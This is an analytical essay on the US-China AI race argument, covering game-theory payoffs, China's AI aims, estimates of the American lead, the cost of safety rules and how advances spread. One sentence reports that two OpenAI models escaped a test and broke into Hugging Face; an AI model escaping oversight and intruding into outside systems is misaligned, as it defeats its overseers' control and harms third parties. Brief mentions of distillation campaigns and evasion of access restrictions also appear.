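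Training the most advanced models still takes a very large number of chips, which few companies make. In this respect AI resembles nuclear weapons more than gene-splicing, and a government that wanted to slow a rival could try to limit its access to chips.

### When a rival's choice depends on ours

In the hydrogen bomb case, Stalin would probably have gone ahead whatever Truman did. Other rivals' choices can depend on how dangerous the technology is, as Grace shows with simple games. Two countries each have ten units of wealth and can build a powerful technology for one unit. If only one builds it, that country takes everything the other has. In an ordinary arms race, each country does best by building, whatever the other does.

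Now suppose that building also brings a 50 percent chance of a disaster that destroys everyone's wealth. The table gives one country's average gain or loss.

| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| We build | −6 | −1 |
| We hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each country now does best by copying the other. If the rival builds, a country loses 6 by building too and 10 by holding back. If the rival holds back, building loses a unit on average, so both can hold back without either regretting it.

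With these payoffs, a country should build whatever its rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and never build if it is above 90 percent. Between those figures, it should match its rival. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and the loss from extinction would surely exceed the value of the prize. If each country lost a hundred units in a disaster instead of ten, the range in which both would rather stop together would start at about 8 percent.

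The game also explains how Sakharov and Fermi could both have been right. A pledge might have suited both countries, but not if Stalin expected the Americans to break it or thought the bomb was safe enough to be worth having. The rival's choice depends on the danger it sees. An American government that considers AI extremely dangerous can't assume that Beijing agrees. If it stops without telling Beijing why, or without proving that it has stopped, it may not change what Beijing does.

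Racing may not be the best reply even to a rival that is certain to continue. In a larger model by Grace, a careful country faces one that puts all its effort into speed. Unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Half of any safety work by the careful country also benefits its rival. If the careful country races, it has an even chance of winning, but with an unsafe system. If it works only on safety, it is sure to lose, but the winner's system is much safer. In the model, working only on safety is the better choice. The result would change if the rival ignored the research, or if the rival's victory were much worse than Grace assumes. She presents the model mainly as a warning against trusting intuitions about races.

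### Does China want to win this race?

American companies and officials often describe a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental tasks. One objection, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that a race needs "at least two competitors trying to win". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies AI risk, also disputes the American account in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In an article for The Wire China the same year, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They say that most of the influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was close, and that the country's leaders had not made it a national goal. They think the real race is between American companies that use China as a justification.

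Americans have exaggerated Chinese plans before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in government funding. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended that the United States start a project of that kind. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence about China threadbare. These episodes resemble the report of a Soviet nuclear bomber, but they provide little evidence about China's plans today.

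China's official plans mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's main national strategy for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on getting industries to use AI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this commits it to very little. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese official who uses it may mean something less dramatic than an American would. Transformer's author is writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. But Chan also told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services and are not aiming for AGI.

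In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) summarises Beijing's goal as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. He also writes that the Chinese government agrees with Washington that the country with the most powerful AI will set global standards and win the coming decades. If so, Chinese leaders have a reason to want the best models, even though their plans are about factories and hospitals. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, Ma (2026) interprets Xi's appearance at the World AI Conference in July as part of a push to make AI a pillar of geopolitical strategy.

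Some writers in the party press also want China to lead. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (on what people need more of as AI grows stronger), Yang Jianlei (2026) says China must work out how to move from following to leading. His aim, like OpenAI's, is to win, but he wants China to find a cheaper route by relying on its industry, data and energy supply, rather than copying what he sees as the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity.

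### Choice or shortage

China may be concentrating on using AI because it can't get enough chips to do anything else. Chan thinks policy and the chip shortage both play a part. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese developers have made their models more efficient, partly because American export controls left them little choice. With ten times as many chips, they might build the giant training clusters that Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't see today.

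Chan does compare one Chinese effort to the Manhattan Project, but it is for semiconductors. In its Five-Year Plan, the government promises "extraordinary measures" to get around export controls, and Chinese chips made up 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025. A government that only wanted AI in every factory would need those chips too, so we can't infer from the programme what Beijing would do with them. The programme does show that China's behaviour depends on America's. Chan says two rounds of American restrictions made chip-making a higher priority.

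Transformer argues that a serious state effort to build AGI would require the government to concentrate computing power, and it has found no sign of this in China. This is good evidence against a secret state project but weaker evidence against a race, because the American government hasn't concentrated computing power either. Private companies are racing to build AGI in the United States, and they could do the same in China.

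### What Beijing says about the danger

If Grace's games are any guide, China's willingness to stop depends on how dangerous its leaders think advanced AI is. VandeHei wrote in September 2026 that the regime worried little about "humanity-ending rogue AI" and was most afraid of AI turning against the regime itself. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, likewise considers China's AI race inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in the Straits Times, reports that Beijing dismissed that September's American warnings as "fearmongering".

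A government with these fears has reasons to restrain AI that are unrelated to extinction. A model that officials can't control is a political threat even if it never harms anyone. But the same fears can justify going faster if officials believe that foreign AI will be used against them and that they need their own for defense.

The party's publications have taken loss of control more seriously than VandeHei suggests. In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The website of Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal, then carried a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong writes that more and more people regard the risk as real, and wants leading companies to develop AI cautiously. He also says that refusing to develop or use AI is never the answer, and that governance should speed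 up alongside development and use. Many Western supporters of safety rules hold a similar view. Zhong blames the American incident on a country that pays too little attention to safety.

In November Qiushi went further, warning of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

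Three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Xi had also called for cooperation on AI in July. 新华社's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary from the same state news agency, quotes him saying that AI should not be one country's solo but a symphony of global cooperation.

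Such statements are easy to make insincerely, and the Soviet Union even signed a treaty on biological weapons that it was about to break. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that China would never consider restraint. None of them says that China would slow down if the United States did, or that it would hold back first. Grace notes that China could propose that both countries slow down. If American politicians refuse to slow down only because China would go ahead, that proposal would remove their reason.

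### What Chinese companies are doing

The government's goals don't determine what Chinese companies will do. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. By November, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improving AI a very plain idea. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were describing advisers and officials in 2025, and their account fits the companies of late 2026 less well.

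Chinese companies' models are close behind the best American ones. VandeHei puts the gap at about half a year. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, came fourth among 189 models tested by the research firm Artificial Analysis, according to Zhou Li's essay on AI's development and governance, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026). A company can produce a model like that without any interest in AGI, because better models attract more customers. So even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China isn't racing, it wouldn't necessarily stop. Its companies would go on improving their products and pass today's American models fairly soon.

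How fast they would advance after that is less clear. Yang concedes that China has long practised "follower" innovation, improving on what others started, and that most of the theoretical breakthroughs in AI came from the West. Chinese developers have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Both would be harder if American progress stopped. But Chan warns against attributing Chinese success to copying alone. DeepSeek and Moonshot have each invented ways for models to process long texts with less computing power, and American researchers recognise the work as original.

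Suppose the United States stopped improving its models for a year and Chinese companies were six months behind. If they kept up their speed, they would finish the year six months ahead. If they slowed to half speed once they had nobody to follow, they would be three months ahead, and if they depended entirely on American advances, they would only catch up. The strong reading of premise 1 assumes the first outcome. The evidence doesn't rule out any of them, but the last is unlikely given how much original research Chinese companies do.

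### American rivals and open-weight developers

Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. If one American company held back, the others would almost certainly go ahead, since they are only months apart. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute argues that the belief that "if one company doesn’t achieve it, another will" gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The belief is reasonable for a company, but not for a government that can bind all the companies with one law.

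Open-weight developers are spread across more countries. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all published the weights of their leading models this year, and Meta released an open-weight model in August. These models would remain available during an American pause, and people everywhere could keep adapting them. Building a much more capable successor would be harder. Zhou writes that Europe, where France's Mistral is the best-known developer, depends heavily on American capital and must import 60 percent of its AI chips from Nvidia. If the United States were determined to slow AI worldwide, it could refuse to supply those chips, though this would badly damage its relations with Europe. China is the only country that could soon continue frontier development without American help, and it is also short of chips.

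### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to see what Chinese developers do when American models stop improving. The pause would have to last longer than China's lag. Anthropic's six-week delay is weak evidence because its American competitors continued and Chinese companies still had existing models to catch up with. If the lag is six months, even a nationwide pause would have to last most of a year before anyone could tell whether Chinese progress was slowing because developers there had no one to follow.

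Observers can learn something without waiting for a pause by watching the few areas where Chinese models are already ahead. Zhou reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, above the American models GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, and that Kimi K3 led a ranking for building web pages. If Chinese developers keep improving at the same rate in these areas, with no American model to learn from, it will be hard to argue that their progress depends on American progress. If they repeatedly stall until an American company finds the next step, the strong reading is probably wrong.

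How Chinese companies and their government use additional chips would reveal more about their aims. A company that wants its models widely used will devote most of the chips to serving customers, while one racing to build the most capable system will use them for ever larger training runs. If the Chinese government pooled the country's chips for a single training run, that would be strong evidence that it was racing. If it ordered a company to hold back a finished model that it considered too dangerous, without waiting for the United States to do the same, that would be equally strong evidence that China can stop.

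## Do safety rules cost a country its lead?

If Chinese companies kept improving their models during an American delay, the United States would keep its lead only if the delay were shorter than the lead. Premise 4 is that safety rules would cause a longer delay than that, but recent estimates of the lead differ by a factor of three.

### How far ahead the United States is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag at about three months, the lowest recent figure. Raschka takes the best open-weight model and finds when a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, first matched its score on a broad index run by Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

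A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, or 52 days if we count to October 23, when Moonshot began selling access to the model. The lag also depends on which index is used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on another scale, ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

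Raschka compares open models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison of China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, so the United States trails China by about three months in open-weight models.

Estimates of the open-weight lag are higher for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. The top open-weight model in October 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. On its general index, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

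Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own hacking tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held".

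A model can be close to the best overall and still far behind at hacking. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 came fourth in a general ranking in July. That same month, the British and American governments published a joint test of its hacking ability, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

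David Sacks estimated in a Fox Business interview, reported by Moriarty, that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China in AI as a whole. A year earlier he had said three to six months. According to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, the White House explained that he meant only models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. If both estimates were right, the American lead grew by about three months in a year when California and New York both passed laws on frontier models. New models such as Mythos probably explain the growth, but it doesn't support the idea that those laws were reducing the lead.

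The size of the measured lead also depends heavily on who picks the tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that its V4 model was about two months behind the American frontier in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the gap at eight months. The government's testers had committed to their tests before seeing the results, and two of the tests used questions that were not public. On a well-known public science exam, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to a public exam, deliberately or not, and an exam can't show much of a gap when every leading model gets nearly full marks.

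To combine different tests, the government's testers borrowed a method from school examinations. They gave each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and assumed that the chance of success is

*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))*

They then estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and scaled ability so that 200 more points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. So a gap of "eight months" can be a considerable difference in ability. Caixin Global (2026) reports that 2.7 percent separated the top American and Chinese models in Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Converting a figure like that into months requires knowing how fast scores on those tests were rising.

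Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. All these measurements leave out unreleased models, so the lead in research could be longer or shorter than the lead in products. It is reasonable to assume a lead of three to nine months when judging a safety rule.

### What China asks of its own developers

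China offers a rough test of premise 4, because it regulated AI more heavily than the United States while catching up. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations, starting in 2021 with rules on recommendation algorithms. The regulation with the greatest effect covers generative AI and came into force in August 2023. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer has to register it with the government and test it extensively, mainly to make sure it doesn't break China's censorship rules.

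A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, gives the details. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, covering subjects from subversion of state power to age discrimination, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of a sample acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate list of forbidden questions. It must answer nearly all of a third list of harmless questions, so that a developer can't pass with a model that refuses everything. Developers must also check their training data, and may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful.

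These rules did cause delays. Sheehan writes that some companies waited several months for permission, and that others gave up on generative AI and moved to industrial applications. In mid-2023 the best Chinese models were already far behind, and he says the gap looked likely to widen. It narrowed instead, while the government kept adding requirements, including labels on AI-generated content and protection for users' mental health.

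He credits the improvement to China's researchers and the engineering strength of companies such as Alibaba, not to the rules. He thinks American companies have since regained some ground because they have more money and computing power. He also thinks China's approach to regulation did less damage than one comprehensive law might have. Officials issued narrow rules quickly, left the details to technical standards that companies helped write, and learned from years of meetings with developers, which made approvals faster and more sensible.

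China's example disproves the claim that a country can't gain ground while regulating AI heavily, but it doesn't show how much the rules held back Chinese models. Nobody knows how good those models would be if the companies that left the field had stayed. China was also following, and a follower can recover from delays more easily than a leader because it can copy solutions the leader has already found.

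A clause in the 2023 regulation may explain more. It exempts companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer waiting for permission to release one model could keep training the next. China therefore delayed products much more than research, and its experience provides little evidence about the effects of a rule that stops training.

### What safety rules would add to the cost of training

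Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the cost of the rules that American safety advocates were proposing in 2025. It considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. All three would require large developers to make disclosures and to test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

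1. Two nonprofits that do this kind of testing, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets that he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work.
2. He expects a model of the GPT-6 generation to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing adds a thousandth or less.
3. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent of training costs in all.
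4. Advocates' next requests, outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 percent.

He compares this with America's roughly tenfold advantage in compute. If training costs rise by 2 percent, a developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best can still train one 9.8 times as large.

Alexander also says that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, so his percentages can be converted into time. If each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, multiplying costs by *k* causes a delay of log₁₀(*k*) × 12 to 24 months. A 2 percent increase would mean a delay of three to six days, and a 10 percent increase would mean two to four weeks. Doubling the cost of training would mean a delay of roughly four to seven months, enough to lose most leads in the range above.

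The weakest number in the calculation is the price of a training run. If a run costs $1 billion instead of $25 billion, $25 million of testing adds 2.5 percent, or only four to eight days. If the true burden is ten times the cost of the tests, as people at AI companies say, it adds 25 percent, or five to ten weeks. Alexander's conclusion holds for the tests themselves across a wide range of prices, but it is less secure for the staff time and delay, which he could only estimate by asking around.

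The compute advantage has also changed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. If that advantage were worth one to two years, American models should be further ahead than three to nine months. Chinese developers evidently recover some of the difference by copying and by using their chips more efficiently. Extra chips can't recover the days a developer loses while its model waits for a tester, so delay needs a separate calculation.

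Alexander makes an exception for laws on how people use AI. Colorado's 2024 law required yearly assessments from any school, hospital or employer that used AI to make important decisions. He thinks such duties could deter small organisations from using AI at all. He also thinks China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster, with models that are only good enough. If he is right, rules on the use of AI are more likely to hurt the United States than rules on the safety of frontier models.

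He also argues that some safety rules could lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes developers describe how they protect their models' weights, and a thief who copies the weights catches up at once. In an invented example, a country has a six-month lead, and better security cuts the chance of a theft this year from 20 percent to 15 percent. That saves an average of nine days of lead, more than the three to six days lost to the 2 percent. The real saving might be smaller, because a duty to describe security doesn't guarantee better security.

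### A 30-day test

Trump's June 2026 order lets frontier developers voluntarily give the government a finished model for up to 30 days of testing before public release. If Congress made the full 30 days mandatory for all of them, a developer with a three-month lead over its Chinese rival would reach the market two months ahead, and one with a nine-month lead would reach it eight months ahead.

If the researchers kept working while the testers had one model, the next would also come out 30 days later than without the rule, not 60. So the rule would shorten the public lead by 30 days in total, however many models it covered. If the developer had to stop work during each test, the delays would add up. The table assumes that the developer finishes four models a year and that its rival's pace doesn't change.

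| What the rule does | A 3-month lead after one year | A 3-month lead after three years | A 9-month lead after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a report but no waiting | 3 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Holds each public release for 30 days while research continues | 2 months in products, 3 in research | 2 months in products, 3 in research | 8 months in products, 9 in research |
| Makes all work take 5 percent longer | 2.4 months | 1.3 months | 7.3 months |
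| Stops all work for 30 days at each release | 1 month behind | 9 months behind | 3 months behind |

The 5 percent slowdown causes less delay than the 30-day hold at first, but its delay keeps growing and passes 30 days in less than two years. Someone who cares about the lead should therefore worry less about a fixed wait than about paperwork that takes up researchers' time every week.

A 30-day hold is short compared with the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its general index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, or a little over one point a month. The gap between open and closed models averaged eight points this year.

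The actual loss could be less than a month. Developers already test their models before release, so if a company's own tests take three weeks and the government runs its tests at the same time, the law adds only nine days. A rival that trains on the American model's outputs also has to wait for that model to come out. But the delay costs the developer a month of revenue from the new model, and a company that spends heavily on its next model may need the money.

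Delaying a model's public release doesn't prevent the danger from its developer using it internally. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build its successor would address that danger, but it would slow research. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, a lab that waits 90 days does 90 days' work instead of 108. With two such models a year, it loses 36 days of work annually, and a rival that doesn't wait would erase a three-month lead in about two and a half years. If AI sped up AI research more than this, the rule would set the lab back further, but there would also be more danger for it to prevent.

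### Evidence that regulation reduces innovation

Economists have good evidence that regulation can make companies innovate less. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied French labour law. When a French company reaches 50 employees, it takes on additional duties, including profit-sharing and formal consultation with its workers. A company with 48 employees that invents something successful will probably have to hire more people, and so bear the cost of these duties.

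The three economists used records covering all French firms. The share of companies that innovate normally rises with size, but they found it falls sharply just below 50 employees. They also looked at what happened when demand in a company's export markets grew for reasons outside its control. Companies usually respond by patenting more, but those just under the threshold responded much less. This second test is convincing because it's hard to think of another reason for companies with 45 to 49 employees to react so differently from those with 40.

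The economists then fitted a model of the French economy to these results. It implies that the law lowers total innovation by about 5.4 percent and leaves the public worse off by the equivalent of 2.2 percent of consumption. Nearly all the lost innovation was incremental. Companies near the threshold that still innovated tended to try something more radical, because a small improvement was no longer worth the cost of growing.

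If the whole American AI industry slowed by 5.4 percent, it would lose about two-thirds of a month every year. A three-month lead would last between four and five years, and a nine-month lead nearly 14.

Studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation find larger effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but nobody can predict which new apps will become popular. The economists estimate that in the long run consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps. The study mostly compares the store before and after the law, so other changes in the app business that year could account for part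 of the drop.

Two other studies compare Europe with the United States, which helps rule out worldwide trends. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in the first version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, found 17.6 percent fewer venture capital deals for EU companies relative to American ones, and 39.6 percent less money in the average deal. Their data cover only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law. Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found that two years after the law took effect, European firms were storing 26 percent less data in the cloud than comparable American firms and doing 15 percent less computing there.

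The evidence closest to what Sacks fears comes from medical devices. High-risk devices need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before sale. Ariel Dora Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind waited about 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer for approval than the devices that followed it. That additional wait is longer than many estimates of the American lead in AI. Frontier models are by definition among the first of their kind, so an agency that treated them like new devices could do the damage Sacks predicts.

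### Bradford's reply

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, agrees that Europe has fallen behind in technology but disputes the usual explanation that regulation held it back. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she attributes the gap to four other differences. European start-ups face many national markets instead of one. They have less venture capital, and harsher bankruptcy laws punish founders who fail. Europe has also been worse at attracting talented immigrants, who founded or co-founded many of the leading American technology companies.

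The dates support her. Amazon, Google and Facebook all started between 1994 and 2004, and the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, so it would be hard to explain the absence of a European Google by that law. Europe had a weaker privacy law from 1995, though, so regulation may have played some part earlier.

Bradford's reply works well against Cruz, who compares the internet industries of Europe and America and credits light rules for the difference. It doesn't refute the studies of French labour law or European apps, which compare similar companies or look at the same market before and after a law. Europe could have lost thousands of apps because of a privacy law, even though it would have trailed America without the law.

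Bradford's explanation is similar to Sheehan's for China. Both think money, talent and market size matter much more than regulation. But those advantages build up over many years, while a three-month lead could disappear during one badly designed approval process. So a country with every advantage Bradford lists can still lose its lead for a time because of a rule.

### How far the evidence carries over to frontier models

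The French result depends on a threshold that companies can avoid by staying small. Some AI laws have one too, such as California's SB 53, which places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up most of their business to get back under that limit, so they have little reason to hold back growth. A challenger with $450 million in revenue might hesitate to grow past it, although publishing a safety policy costs much less than meeting the French duties for every employee.

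The European privacy law affected almost every company that handled personal data, including app developers with no lawyers. Frontier AI rules cover perhaps a dozen companies, which already employ large safety and legal teams. The privacy law also restricted the use of data, which many digital products depend on. A safety law that limited what developers could train on might reduce innovation similarly. The results on data storage are much weaker evidence about the effects of a duty to test a finished model.

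Abiri says the case for deregulation assumes that safety rules cause serious delay. He is right to question that assumption for the disclosure laws in California and New York, but he would be wrong to question it for a licence that took as long as approval for a new medical device. Whether a licence would take that long depends partly on how well the agency knows what it is looking for. Stern found that the newness of a device's technology had little to do with the delay, and that approval became much faster once the agency had published clear guidelines. AI testers are at a disadvantage because even a developer may not know what result would show that a model is safe, as Anthropic found with its biological tests.

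Lawmakers could limit the damage with a deadline, as American drug regulation does for an early stage of development. A company that wants to begin testing a new drug on people files an application and may start after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration tells it to wait.

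## Does being first make a country safer?

The harm in losing a month or two to a safety rule depends on what the lead is worth. Premise 3 of the race argument is that leading in AI is better than following, and people who believe it expect a lead to bring military superiority, economic dominance, control over technical standards and time to work on safety. Some of these need a much longer lead than others. Three months is enough to test a model thoroughly, but it is hard to see how a country could dominate the world with software that its rival will have three months later.

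### What a lead is supposed to buy

Arbel and Tokson quote J.D. Vance's fear that a pause would leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote Trump's Action Plan, which says that whoever builds the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards for AI and gain economically and militarily. The plan compares this contest to the race to the Moon. They reply that AI has no finish line, unlike the space race, which ended when astronauts planted a flag. To win permanently, the leading country would have to use a temporary advantage to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson want politicians to say so if this is what they mean by winning.

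The United States has had an overwhelming military lead before, when it was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. In those years the Soviet Union took control of most of Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. The American monopoly may have stopped Stalin from going further, so it was probably worth having. But it ended after four years because American leaders weren't willing to use it to stop the Soviet bomb programme by force.

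The economic benefits of being first are also uncertain. A social network becomes more useful to each member as others join, which protects the first company to grow large. Arbel and Tokson see few such effects in AI, so customers can switch when a cheaper model appears. They concede that companies may find ways to keep their customers. Chhabra, who wants America to lead, warns that it could get ahead in building models and still "lose the marathon" if China puts AI to use faster. A country with more factories could gain more from a slightly worse model than its rival gains from a better one. Chhabra estimates that China's manufacturing and defence base is more than twice the size of America's, and that its shipbuilding capacity is over 200 times as large.

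If customers can switch models easily, selling them a model gives a country little control over standards. Buying chips and data centres commits them for longer, which helps to explain why Chhabra wants other countries to buy American models, chips and data centres together.

A short lead can make a country safer by giving it time for safety work, but only if the country is willing to give up some of its lead to do that work. Anthropic made a similar choice when it delayed the initial training of a model to allow for more security work.

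### How advances spread

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Open-weight models have spread techniques in both directions between the United States and China. DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama, and after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Meta reportedly assembled engineers in "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

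Arbel and Tokson's most important example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024 as the company's first reasoning model. Researchers had long suspected that models would improve if they did more computing before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but o1 showed that the approach worked, and competitors redirected their efforts towards it. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (November 2024) describes how other researchers took a shortcut, using simple distillation to surpass o1's preview version in mathematical reasoning.

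According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have used distillation to produce highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Chinese companies have allegedly collected far more. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation involving 16 million exchanges. By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that one Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

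A rival can also steal a model. Companies keep their models in networked data centres, which are easier to break into than classified government facilities. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company.

They also give two examples of technology that hasn't spread quickly. American stealth aircraft were in service by the 1980s, and China's first stealth fighter entered service in 2017. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and export controls prevent China from buying them. Copying these technologies takes factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that engineers learn on the job. AI advances, by contrast, spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change employers.

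AI depends on both kinds of technology, because developers train their models on chips that ASML's machines help to make. Chhabra estimated in December 2025 that companies produced perhaps a hundred times as many American-designed AI chips as Chinese ones. The American lead in chips could therefore last for years even if each new training method leaks within months.

Abiri goes further and says that AI advantages "evaporate in months". He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. But the gap did not close after that, and recent estimates still put the United States three to nine months ahead. Followers keep learning what the leader knew some months ago, but they stay behind because the leader has made further progress by then.

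A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes this precise. In a simplified version, the leader advances at pace *a*, the follower's own research advances at pace *b*, and a share *δ* of the gap *G* between them leaks to the follower each month:

*monthly change in G = a − b − δG*

The gap stops changing when the leader's faster research offsets the leaks, which happens at *G = (a − b) / δ*. In an invented example, one unit is a month of the leader's progress at its present rate. The follower would manage half a unit a month by itself, and a tenth of the gap leaks each month, so the gap settles at five units, or a five-month lead. The leader keeps that lead as long as it keeps advancing, even though none of its discoveries stays secret for long.

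### If AI speeds up AI research

Chris Brose makes the best argument for valuing even a small lead, which is that better AI helps to build the next AI. The leader may then pull ahead faster than its knowledge leaks to rivals.

| What changes | Gap in capability | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 units | 5 months |
| Both countries' own research doubles in speed | 10 units | 5 months |
| Only the leader's research doubles in speed | 15 units | 7.5 months |
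| Only the leader's research doubles in speed, and half as much leaks | 30 units | 15 months |

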